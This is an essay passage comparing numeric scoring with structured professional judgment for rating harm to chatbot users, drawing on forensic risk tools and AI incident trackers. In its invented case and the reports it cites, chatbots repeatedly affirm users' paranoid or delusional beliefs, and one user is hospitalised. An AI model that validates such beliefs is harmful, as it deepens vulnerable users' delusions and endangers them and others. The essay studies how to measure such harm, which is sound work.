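# Numeric scoring or structured professional judgment for classifying harm to chatbot users

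## What incident reviewers decide and the methods they can use

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to answer a user's messages in ordinary language. Most conversations with chatbots are harmless, but some users have come to harm during or after them. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), a commentary based on academic databases and press reports, gathers accounts of suicide, self-harm, delusions and eating disorders. Incident reviewers at companies, regulators and incident databases classify such cases after someone reports a harm or an automated system detects signs of one.

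Forensic psychologists, who work for courts, prisons and secure hospitals, have dealt with a related problem for much longer. They have to assess which offenders and patients are likely to be violent in future, and their debate about how to do it goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinical and statistical prediction. Some favor a fixed scoring rule built from the records of past cases. Others want an expert to work through a structured guide and then make a judgment. Either approach might in principle suit a reviewer of chatbot incidents.

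### An invented case

In an invented case, an adult man with no known psychiatric history talks to a chatbot every night for three weeks. He believes his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot repeatedly affirms the belief. During these weeks he sleeps little and uses cannabis. He confronts a neighbour and ends up in hospital.

Nobody has established whether he held the belief before the first conversation, whether the cannabis use was new, or exactly what happened between him and the neighbour. Real files often have similar gaps. The story is also plausible. Psychiatric Times describes one case in which a chatbot agreed with a user that his neighbours were spying on him, and another in which a chatbot convinced a man with no history of mental illness that he lived in a simulated reality.

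### Three decisions

A reviewer of this man's file has to decide how severely he has already been harmed, whatever the cause. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database, uses a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) lists the ten types of harm the scale covers, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. None of the ten has psychological harm in its name, so a reviewer would first have to decide whether an admission like this man's counts as physical harm, and then how severe it was.

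The reviewer also has to decide whether the chatbot contributed to what happened. The man was short of sleep and using cannabis, and he may have suspected his neighbours before he used the chatbot. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Entries in public databases tend to use hedged language about causes. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 951*, which concerns two teenagers who used the companion service Character.AI, the editors write "allegedly" and "reportedly" about the links to a suicide and to violence against parents. The entry also has a machine-assigned label that gives "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause.

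The reviewer must finally decide whether further harm is likely enough to act on. This is a prediction, and the reviewer has to specify which harm it covers, since the man might deteriorate, he might hurt the neighbour, or the same chatbot might be affirming similar beliefs for other users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a process for violence. Automated systems flag conversations, which trained staff then read in context. In the more worrying cases, an in-depth investigation assesses the overall level of risk "using structured criteria". If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. The post does not list the criteria, so an outsider cannot tell whether they work as a score or as a guide to judgment.

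Official schemes already separate some of these decisions. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) starts by distinguishing actual harm, which it calls an incident, from potential harm, which it calls a hazard. The European rules cover all three decisions in turn. As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, a provider considers whether the incident is serious and whether the provider's system is linked to it, and after reporting must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

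The forensic evidence is against using the severity of a case to judge future risk. Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Assessment for Future Offending*, call the seriousness of an offence "a very poor proxy for future risk" and describe it as virtually unrelated to later offending. Their evidence concerns offenders, and chatbot users may differ, but severity and future risk could diverge for chatbot users too. For example, a user who has died can suffer no further harm, while one who is mildly distressed tonight may be in danger next week.

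Psychologists built the forensic tools for prediction. Heilbrun and colleagues define risk assessment as the formal appraisal of the probability that an offender will reoffend or commit particular violent acts. A high score on such a tool is not evidence that a past assault was severe, and it does not identify what caused the assault. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* proposes using one of these methods to assess whether a defendant was criminally responsible at the time of the offence. That would extend the method beyond its original purpose, and a reviewer who used a forensic tool to rate severity or contribution would be extending it in much the same way.

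### Three methods

In unstructured judgment, an expert reaches an opinion without a fixed list of factors or a fixed rule. Harris, in *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment*, describes it as the exercise of "educated intuition". For example, a psychiatrist might read the man's conversations, talk to him for an hour and conclude that he is likely to confront the neighbour again. A colleague with the same file might pay more attention to the cannabis. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out that the name can mislead a little, since a clinician may well impose some structure on the evaluation. But that structure varies between clinicians, and perhaps between patients.

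An actuarial instrument is a scoring rule with items and weights fitted to recorded outcomes. Its total score corresponds to an observed rate of the outcome. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is a standard example. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers developed the VRAG. They followed 618 violent offenders with mental disorders from a centre in Penetanguishene, Canada, for an average of nearly seven years after discharge, and recorded new charges and convictions for violence. They then selected items and weighted each one by how well it separated groups with different rates of reoffending.

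An assessor scores a person on 12 items, adds up the points and looks up the total in one of nine bins. The sixth bin covers totals between +7 and +13, and 44% of the people in that bin in the original sample went on to reoffend violently. Insurers work in a similar way, since they can set a premium from the claims record without a theory of why some customers crash more often than others. If an assessor thinks the total is wrong for a particular person and reports a different category, this is called an override.

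Structured professional judgment (SPJ) uses a fixed list of factors but does not add them into a total score. The factors usually come from a review of the research literature, whereas an actuarial instrument takes its items from the analysis of outcome data. The assessor gathers information, rates whether each factor is present and considers how relevant it is to the case. The assessor then writes a formulation, which explains why harm occurred or might occur in this case, and a plan for managing the risk. Finally, the assessor gives a summary risk rating of low, moderate or high. According to *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, this rating reflects which factors are present, how they interact and how well treatment or supervision is likely to contain them.

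An assessor using the HCR-20, a guide to 20 risk factors for violence, might find only a few of them in a patient and still judge the risk high because the patient has just stopped his medication and has threatened a named person. The method allows two patients with the same number of factors to receive different ratings.

### Why a severity score is not actuarial

Suppose a reviewer rates the severity of the invented case 7 out of 10. This is a numeric rating, a number that a rater assigns on a scale without outcome data to support it. It looks like a VRAG total, but nobody has followed up the users in past cases rated 7 to count how many came to further harm.

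Somebody could try to build the missing part by recording a set of facts about each of several thousand incidents, following the users for six months, keeping and weighting the facts that predicted a hospital admission, and publishing the admission rate for each total score. If 50 of the 200 users with a given score were admitted, the observed rate for that score would be 25%. The instrument would then be actuarial, but it would no longer be a severity scale, because it would estimate the chance of a later event.

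Little data is available for this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* starts from the premise that incidents are not reported systematically. It warns that a raw count of incidents combines people's willingness to report, how widely companies have deployed the systems, and how often harm occurs for a given amount of use. A database built from news stories leaves out most of the uneventful cases, which are needed to calculate a rate.

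Existing severity scores for AI incidents are numeric ratings. Mylius's tool, which supplies the MIT tracker, relies on an LLM judge, a language model that applies a written rubric to a conversation or an incident report. The model first summarises the reports and sorts the harms into categories. It then separately rates the severity of each harm from structured information alone, because the commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. Mylius estimates from spot checks that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. This check is useful, but it compares two ratings, neither of which has been checked against outcomes.

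Such ratings also allow only limited arithmetic, because a severity scale is ordinal: its steps have an order but no known size. An 8 is worse than a 4, but there is no reason to call it twice as bad. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) advise against taking the mean of ordinal scores at all.

### Measuring whether predictions come true

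Predictive validity is how well an assessment separates people who later have the outcome from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scored higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two users who later came to harm had scored 8 and 5, and two who did not had scored 6 and 2. The harmed user has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Rossegger and colleagues found an AUC of 0.72 when they tested the VRAG on 206 offenders released in the Swiss canton of Zurich.

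Calibration is the match between the stated probability of an outcome and how often it happens. If a tool gives 100 people a 10% risk each, about ten of them should have the outcome. The AUC cannot reveal poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every stated probability leaves it unchanged. In the Zurich study, for example, Rossegger and colleagues observed a rate of 19% in the sixth VRAG bin, where the published rate was 44%. The instrument ranked the Swiss offenders tolerably well but overstated the risk of most of them.

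Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases in which the predicted outcome occurs. If a company flags 50 users as likely to come to harm and 15 do, the PPV is 0.30. Heilbrun and colleagues report that in studies from the 1970s, clinicians relying on their own judgment were wrong in about two-thirds of their predictions of violence, a PPV of about one third. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) found that the PPVs of formal tools ranged from 0.30 to 0.74 for violent reoffending among patients who had left secure hospitals.

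Part of that spread may come from the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the group. In Zurich it was 18%, or 37 of the 206 men. If the outcome becomes rarer and the tool is otherwise just as accurate, the PPV falls.

### Measuring whether reviewers agree

AUC, calibration and PPV compare a judgment with a later event, so they can only test predictions of further harm. No later event will show whether the man's hospital stay should have been rated 3 or 4 on MIT's scale. For severity, and usually for contribution, researchers instead measure inter-rater reliability, which is how closely independent raters agree on the same cases. This is a weaker test, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

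The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits scores on a scale. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between cases rather than between ratings of the same case. If the variance between cases is 6 and the variance within them is 2, the ICC is 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75. *Establishing reliable neural health measures in adult cochlear implant users* follows a common convention that treats values below 0.50 as poor and values from 0.75 to 0.90 as good. The ICC has several versions, which can give different values for the same data, so Geijer and colleagues want researchers to report which one they used.

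Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort cases into categories. It corrects for the agreement that they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each call 10 of 100 incidents severe, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Two people assigning ten "severe" labels at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each had called half the incidents severe, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

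When nearly all the answers fall in one category, kappa can be very low even if raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item, but their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two raters, was 0.027. For ordered categories, reviewers can use weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 more heavily than one between 2 and 3. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts who rated the severity of ten incidents had a weighted kappa of 0.31.

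Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters and most kinds of scale. It also tolerates missing ratings, so it can be used when not every reviewer has seen every case. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the formula as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If observed disagreement is 0.2 and chance disagreement is 0.5, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. By the thresholds the paper takes from Krippendorff, an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory and one from 0.67 up to 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions, so classifications with an alpha of 0.6 would count as unreliable.

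## The case for scoring by a fixed rule

Supporters of fixed rules begin with evidence about prediction, because later events can show whether a prediction was right. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed the roughly 20 studies then available in which a clinician and a formula predicted the same outcome, such as a student's grades. He concluded that the formulas did better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl writes that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way".

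William Grove, Meehl and colleagues gathered 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to success at work. Harris reports that the statistical method did better in 64 of them, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, Grove and colleagues (2000) found statistical predictions about 10% more accurate, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. Clinicians did not close the gap when they had more experience or more information than the formula.

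Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reached a similar figure from 67 studies, which gave them 92 effect sizes (standardised measures of the gap between the two methods). In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. For violent or criminal behaviour, Palo Alto University puts the advantage at 17%. These gains are modest. If 13% is a relative improvement, a statistical method would be right about roughly 68 people in 100 where a clinician is right about 60. A stronger argument for rules is that clinicians were rarely more accurate, since applying a formula costs less than a clinician's time. In medicine, however, the few studies that compare diagnostic rules with doctors' own judgment have rarely found the rules to be better.

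Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case in the journal *Science* in 1989 and set two conditions for a fair comparison. The clinician and the formula should work from the same information, and researchers should test the formula on people whose data they did not use to build it. Litwack (2001), whose objections Harris summarises, doubts that the studies of violence meet these conditions. The clinicians may not have seen all the variables that went into the formula, and many studies did not test either method on new samples. He also points out that researchers could follow only people who had left the institution. If clinicians kept the patients who worried them most in hospital, the studies could not show whether those worries were justified.

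Most of these studies also tested unstructured judgment, so they reveal little about SPJ. SPJ's fixed list of factors removes one likely source of clinicians' errors, but the expert still combines the factors without a formula, and the older meta-analyses cannot show how much that step reduces accuracy. Viljoen and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies with more than 45,000 judgments and found that total scores on risk tools predicted offending better than unstructured judgments did. Because they used total scores, they did not test the SPJ summary rating either. Meta-analyses that compare SPJ directly with actuarial tools have found them about equal.

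### Why a rule might do better than an expert

In *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) uses statistical decision theory to explain Meehl's result. According to Recht, the result depends on having few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and predictions that people evaluate only on average.

A rule is hard to beat under these conditions. Suppose 100 past users had identical entries on a form, and 30 of them came to further harm. A rule that predicts "no further harm" for everyone with those entries is right 70 times. A reviewer who has only the form and predicts harm for 30 of the 100 would be right 58 times on average, for 49 of the 70 unharmed users and 9 of the 30 harmed ones. If a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, the best rule may be to flag all 100, but the reviewer still cannot improve on it by choosing among identical forms.

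A reviewer can do better than a fixed rule only with information that the form leaves out, such as the tone of a message or a call from the user's sister. Chatbot incidents have plenty of such information. A conversation may run to many pages, and somebody has to turn it into entries on a form before any rule can apply.

Dawes's psychological explanation, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. One of his examples, Einhorn (1972), resembles the work of an incident reviewer. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features and then rated overall severity. The severity ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival once Einhorn combined them in a statistical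 model. The doctors had apparently identified the relevant features but lost that information when they reduced them to one rating.

Experts are inconsistent as well. Goldberg (1970), another of Dawes's examples, fitted a separate formula to each of 29 clinical psychologists' predictions of whether psychiatric patients would turn out to be neurotic or psychotic. In 26 cases the formula was more accurate than the psychologist whose predictions it was based on. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the psychologist's general policy without the variation from one case to the next. Dawes calls this technique bootstrapping. A company could try it on its reviewers' past decisions without any outcome data.

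A rule can also restrain excessive caution. Harris describes a comparison of three jails by Bonta and Motiuk (1990). Assessors recommended 51% of offenders for a halfway house in the two jails with a scored instrument, and 16% in the jail that relied on subjective decisions. The jails may have held different kinds of people, so the instrument might not explain the whole gap. But incident reviewers have a similar reason to be too cautious, since a death they failed to foresee will probably bring them more blame than an unnecessary escalation.

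### How researchers build an actuarial instrument

A real actuarial instrument requires data on people with and without the outcome it predicts. The VRAG's Canadian sample had to include both people who reoffended and people who did not, because records of reoffenders alone could not have shown how the two groups differed.

The developers also had to decide what would count as the outcome and how long to follow people. The VRAG's developers followed people for nearly seven years on average, while Harris gives three years as an example of a follow-up period. Readers need to know both the definition of the outcome and the length of the follow-up to interpret a rate of reoffending.

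Researchers then code candidate items from the records and keep those associated with the outcome. To see how an item might get its weight, suppose that 180 of 600 offenders (30%) reoffend violently. Of the 200 who had failed on an earlier release, 80 (40%) do so, compared with 100 (25%) of the other 400. A simple scheme adds one point for every five percentage points above the overall rate and subtracts one for every five below, so an earlier failure counts for 2 points and no earlier failure for -1. If both groups had reoffended at the overall rate, the item would have earned no points and the researchers would have dropped it. Items often overlap, so researchers also check whether a new one adds anything to those they already have.

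The researchers then group total scores into bands (the VRAG has nine) and publish the share of people in each band who reoffended. In *Actuarial Risk Assessment Models*, Sreenivasan, Kirkish and colleagues note that the method requires no clinical input and ask whether relying on it alone is good for public safety.

The instrument still needs a test on people who played no part in its construction. Weights that fit one sample very well partly reflect chance patterns in that sample, so accuracy usually falls on a new one. At the University of Oregon, Dawes predicted how faculty would later rate 111 graduate students from their test scores, their earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. With the best-fitting weights, his predictions correlated 0.54 with the ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.38 when he tested fitted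 weights on students he had not used to set them. The published rates may not hold for new people either, as happened with the VRAG in Zurich.

Companies also replace their chatbot models often, sometimes within months, so an outcome table for users of one model could be out of date before the follow-up ended.

### Equal weights

Dawes offers a way around part of this problem. A proper linear model, in his terms, multiplies each item by a weight fitted to outcomes and adds the results. An improper model sets the weights another way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal. He compared both kinds with human judges in five studies. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the true values.

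| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
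| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights did better than the average judge every time, and better than fitted weights in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. The exception had 861 patients and 11 predictors, about 78 patients per predictor. The two studies of grades had the same 90 students and 10 predictors, nine students per predictor. These ratios fit Dawes's advice that researchers need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases.

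Some of the evidence is weak. The figure of 0.19 for the admissions committee at Oregon is based on only 23 students, and the experimenters used a formula to assign the ellipses their values. Dawes also reports a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better, on average, than formulas imitating them. Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, reanalysed the data and got the opposite result.

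Quite large errors in the weights leave much of the ranking intact, provided that no item has the wrong sign. Suppose X and Y are two uncorrelated items on the same scale. If one model counts Y double (X + 2Y) and another counts X double (2X + Y), their scores still correlate at 0.80.

Adding items together also helps when each is weak. If there are M items on a standardised scale, r₁ to r_M are their correlations with the outcome, and r̄ is their average correlation with one another, then the correlation between their equal-weight total and the outcome is:

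(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

If four items each correlate 0.2 with the outcome and 0.1 with one another, their total correlates about 0.35 with the outcome (0.8 / √5.2).

Dawes's result is the best argument for scoring chatbot incidents, because he recommends improper models when nobody can measure the outcome. His example is a university that wants to admit the students who will flourish most in their careers. The university has no good definition of flourishing and would have to wait 20 years to measure it. But it has some idea of which traits go with flourishing, such as ability and past achievement, and it can add up measures of those.

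He also describes a dispute in the 1970s over which bullets the Denver police should use. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what they cared about and ballistics experts how each bullet performed. The policymakers named stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders but could not agree on how to weight them, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet they selected had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. Severity ratings involve a similar mixture of facts and values. A psychiatrist can judge how ill a user became, but outcome data can't show whether a week in hospital is worse than losing one's savings.

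The argument depends on several conditions. Someone has to choose relevant items and know in which direction to score each one. A higher score on an item must go with more of the outcome whatever the values of the other items, which rules out items that are dangerous in some combinations and protective in others. The items should not be negatively correlated. They must be on a common scale before anyone adds them, which normally means subtracting each item's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Dawes says that equal weighting of unlike items without this step "would be nonsensical".

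Even when these conditions hold, an equal-weight total only ranks cases. Remus and Jenicke objected that correlations don't reflect how much worse some mistakes are than others. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative, such as choosing the best applicants for a fixed number of places. That reply suits a company choosing which 50 flagged conversations its staff should read tonight, but it is a poor answer for a provider deciding whether a single incident is serious enough to report, since that requires a threshold. In all five studies, Dawes could also check the weights against an outcome. Without one, it is still reasonable to expect equal weights to work, but a reviewer who gives an item the wrong sign may never find out.

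### An equal-weight score for the invented case

The checklist below scores the case of the man who confronted his neighbour, giving each item equal weight. The items are invented for illustration, and nobody has tested them against outcomes. The checklist covers only the risk of further harm.

| Item | What the file shows | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot repeatedly affirmed a suspicious belief | Yes | 1 |
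| The user talked to it every night for two weeks or more | Yes | 1 |
| The user was sleeping little | Yes | 1 |
| The user was taking cannabis or another drug | Yes | 1 |
| The user has acted on the belief | Yes | 1 |
| The user has a psychiatric history | None known | 0 |
| The user held the belief before using the chatbot | Not known | 0 or 1 |
| The user lives alone | Not known | 0 or 1 |

The man scores 5, or as much as 7 if both unknown items apply. A student who talks to a chatbot every night and sleeps badly, but meets none of the other items, would score 2. A reviewer with time for one file would therefore open the man's first. The total does not mean his risk is five-eighths, or two and a half times the student's.

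Strictly speaking, this count differs from the models Dawes tested because its items are not standardised. Suppose half of the files in the queue mention poor sleep, but only 10% describe someone who has acted on a belief. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no item is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of files with a "yes". That gives 0.5 for sleep and 0.3 for acting on a belief. A "yes" on sleep is therefore (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 standard deviation above the average file, and a "yes" on acting is (1 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 3 standard deviations above it. It seems right that the rarer item should count for more here, but the reviewer needs a reasonable sample of files to calculate these values.

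It is also unclear whether some items raise or lower the risk. Nightly use could mean that the chatbot has replaced the man's friends, or that he is still talking about his fears rather than acting on them. He is also in hospital, which probably lowers the risk for now, but the checklist has no item for that. A reviewer who moved him down the queue for this reason would be overriding the score.

### Two numeric systems for AI harm

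MIT's AI Incident Tracker scores harm that has already happened. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has expanded its five-level scale from ten types of harm to 13. One of the new types is psychological harm, so the invented case would now have an obvious place on the scale. An LLM pipeline built and run by the company Arcola AI assigns the levels.

MIT states that the pipeline agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article. How reassuring this is depends on how closely the experts agree. The two in MIT's June 2026 update had a weighted kappa of only 0.31, although they rated too few incidents to establish much. MIT also warns that the database depends on voluntary reports and that patterns in the ratings are only indicative.

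Even if the tracker's ratings matched those of experts, it would not be actuarial, because a level 4 for psychological harm does not correspond to any observed rate of relapse, readmission or death.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring system called SIM-VAIL. One language model plays a user with a psychiatric vulnerability and talks to a chatbot for up to ten turns. An LLM judge then scores the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, 13 of which concern mental health. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky action. They tried each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier, for a total of 810 conversations. One simulated user resembles the man in the invented case. The paper's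 supplementary tables give the instructions for this user, who is paranoid and considering "confronting perceived persecutors".

Weilnhammer and colleagues validated their scoring more extensively than MIT did. They report a correlation of 0.91 between two judge models and an ICC of 0.75 across repeated conversations. They also collected 488 ratings of single exchanges from 27 clinicians. The LLM judge's scores correlated 0.49 with a clinician's, slightly more than the 0.41 between two clinicians. But the clinicians did not agree well with one another (ICC 0.31), so exceeding their agreement is an easy standard to meet. Agreement on whole conversations was better (ICC 0.73), though the one psychiatrist who rated them also co-wrote the study.

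The researchers also report an AUC of 0.98. This isn't directly comparable to the VRAG's 0.72 in Zurich, which measures how well the VRAG separated people who later reoffended from people who did not. The 0.98 is for an LLM judge separating conversations that the researchers had selected as high-risk from ones they had selected as low-risk. The users in SIM-VAIL are simulated, so nobody in the study could come to harm, and no score can correspond to an observed rate of harm. SIM-VAIL is therefore not actuarial either, despite its careful validation.

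Scores can also change while the ranking stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for concerning behaviour, 1.02, when Anthropic's models played the user and the judge. When Weilnhammer and colleagues gave both roles to OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude's average rose to 1.9. That was still below the next best chatbot's 3.02 in the original test, so Claude kept its lead. The shift matters more to a company that uses a fixed cut-off, because the same chatbot could pass with one set of models and fail with another.

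### What arithmetic the scores allow

Both systems produce ordinal scores. A reviewer can rank incidents within one type of harm, find the median, or count how many reach level 4 because, unlike an average, these do not depend on the size of the steps between levels.

Suppose one chatbot has three incidents with severities of 1, 1 and 5 on a five-level scale, and another has three incidents that all have a severity of 3. The averages are about 2.3 and 3, so the second chatbot looks worse. Now suppose the five levels stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of harm. The averages become 6 and 4, and the first chatbot looks worse. Both sets of values keep the levels in the same order, and the ratings alone are no basis for choosing between them. Anyone who reports an average is assuming that the steps between levels are equal or have some other known size.

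Adding scores across types of harm also assumes that a level 3 financial harm is as bad as a level 3 physical harm. On MIT's scale, "negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so if someone numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and added them up, an incident with no harm at all would score 13, one point for each type. An incident with one catastrophic harm and 12 negligible ones would score 17, which is lower than the 18 for an incident with five harms at the second-lowest level and eight negligible ones.

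SIM-VAIL's scales don't all run in the same direction. A 10 for overall risk means clearly harmful behaviour, while a 10 for therapeutic quality means an exemplary response. Anyone who adds up the 13 mental-health scores has to reverse the therapeutic-quality score first to meet Dawes's condition about direction. The rubric also describes only the two ends of each scale, so a judge has little guidance on how far apart a 4 and a 5 should be. Weilnhammer and colleagues report averages, but they repeated their main comparisons between types of user with methods that assume only an order, and reached the same conclusions. Others who average severity scores could make the same check.

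Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that numerical severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary or inconsistent, so they avoid averages and use only the order of the levels. They measure whether the ratings for a type of harm gather in a few levels or spread evenly across the scale. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, extend the approach to 1,498 incidents from a version of MIT's tracker that still had ten types of harm. They found that ratings were most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms, and suggest that these types may deserve a closer look when someone sets priorities. But concentrated ratings don't necessarily indicate severe harm, because ratings can also gather at the negligible end, as they may for environmental harm, which most AI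 incidents probably don't cause.

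## The case for guided expert judgment

Christopher Webster, Kevin Douglas, Stephen Hart, Randall Kropp, Douglas Boer and their colleagues, the psychologists who developed structured professional judgment, accepted most of Meehl's criticism of unaided clinicians but disagreed with his remedy, scoring rules. They thought the drawbacks of these rules outweighed the gain in consistency. A rule excluded any fact that its designers had left off the form, and it produced a probability without showing clinicians how to lower it.

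Guy (2008), in *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, describes what they did instead. Her account is sympathetic, since Douglas and Hart supervised the thesis. In 1995 members of the group published the first version of the HCR-20, for violence in general, and a guide to spousal assault called the SARA. The SVR-20, for sexual violence, followed in 1997, and the more detailed Risk for Sexual Violence Protocol (RSVP) in 2003. By 2008 Guy counted 16 such guides, four of them for children or adolescents. Some official bodies had also adopted the method by then. In 2007 Scotland's Risk Management Authority decided that assessors examining an offender in detail could use actuarial tools only as part of a structured professional assessment.

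Guy divides any assessment into three decisions: which risk factors to consider and how to measure them, how to combine them, and how to arrive at the final estimate. An actuarial instrument fixes all three, unstructured judgment fixes none of them, and structured professional judgment (SPJ) fixes only the first.

SPJ differs from free opinion because of its fixed list of factors. An assessor who found a patient charming still has to rate his drug use and past violence, and a colleague can see those ratings and dispute them. An SPJ guide also differs from an ordinary checklist, such as a pilot's, which is finished once every box is ticked. An assessor who has rated all 20 factors in the HCR-20 still has most of the work to do.

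### The seven steps of the HCR-20

Version 3 of the HCR-20 dates from 2013. It is for adults who may pose a risk of violence, and its users work mainly in prisons, forensic services and general psychiatry, according to Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)*. Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues (2021) set out its seven steps in *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*.

The assessor first gathers information, usually from interviews, observation and records, then rates each factor as present, possibly or partly present, or absent. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups of factors: ten historical factors covering the person's whole life, five clinical factors covering recent and current functioning, and five risk management factors covering how the person is likely to cope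 given their plans. *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) includes a box for omitting a factor, so assessors don't have to guess when information is missing.

In the third step the assessor rates each factor's relevance to this person as low, moderate or high. Minoudis and colleagues define relevance as the factor's supposed causal role, either in the person's violence or in making the risk harder to manage. Rating only whether a factor is present may not be enough. In their study of 225 men in prisons and secure hospitals, the average rating for past violence was 1.95 out of 2. A factor that nearly everyone has can't distinguish one man from another, but its relevance might, since one man may have fought only when drunk and another to collect debts.

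The fourth step is the formulation, which connects the relevant factors. *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk* (Chevalier, 2017) quotes the manual's advice "to tell a story about an individual" and to derive a theory of that person's risk. The fifth step is to describe specific scenarios of future violence, and the sixth is to recommend ways of managing them.

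Only after that does the assessor give three summary ratings, each low, moderate or high. The first is for future violence and also sets the case's priority. The other two are for serious physical harm and imminent violence. According to the manual for the previous version, "it makes little sense to sum the numbers of risk factors" and apply a cut-off. The current manual also rules out combining the ratings by formula.

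Unlike a high VRAG total, a summary rating of "high" has no observed rate of violence attached to it. Guy explains the rating as a judgment that several factors, or at least one very important one, are present and relevant, and that the person is more likely to be violent unless somebody intervenes. The rating therefore partly describes how much effort the case needs.

### The steps applied to the invented case

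The HCR-20 covers only violence to others, but a reviewer of chatbot incidents also cares about harm to the user. The example below therefore follows the HCR-20's steps but uses factors chosen for the man who confronted his neighbour. Nobody has validated these factors.

| Factor | Present? | Relevance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot affirmed a suspicious belief | Yes | High | He acted on the belief that it affirmed |
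| Little sleep | Yes | High | Lack of sleep can worsen suspicion, and he used the chatbot at night |
| Cannabis use | Yes | Moderate | It can contribute to paranoia, but nobody knows whether the use was new |
| Confrontation with the target of the belief | Yes | High | The neighbour presumably still lives nearby |
| Psychiatric history | None known | Low | The hospital may know more |
| Belief held before he used the chatbot | Omitted | Omitted | Nobody has asked him or his family |

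The reviewer might then write this formulation:

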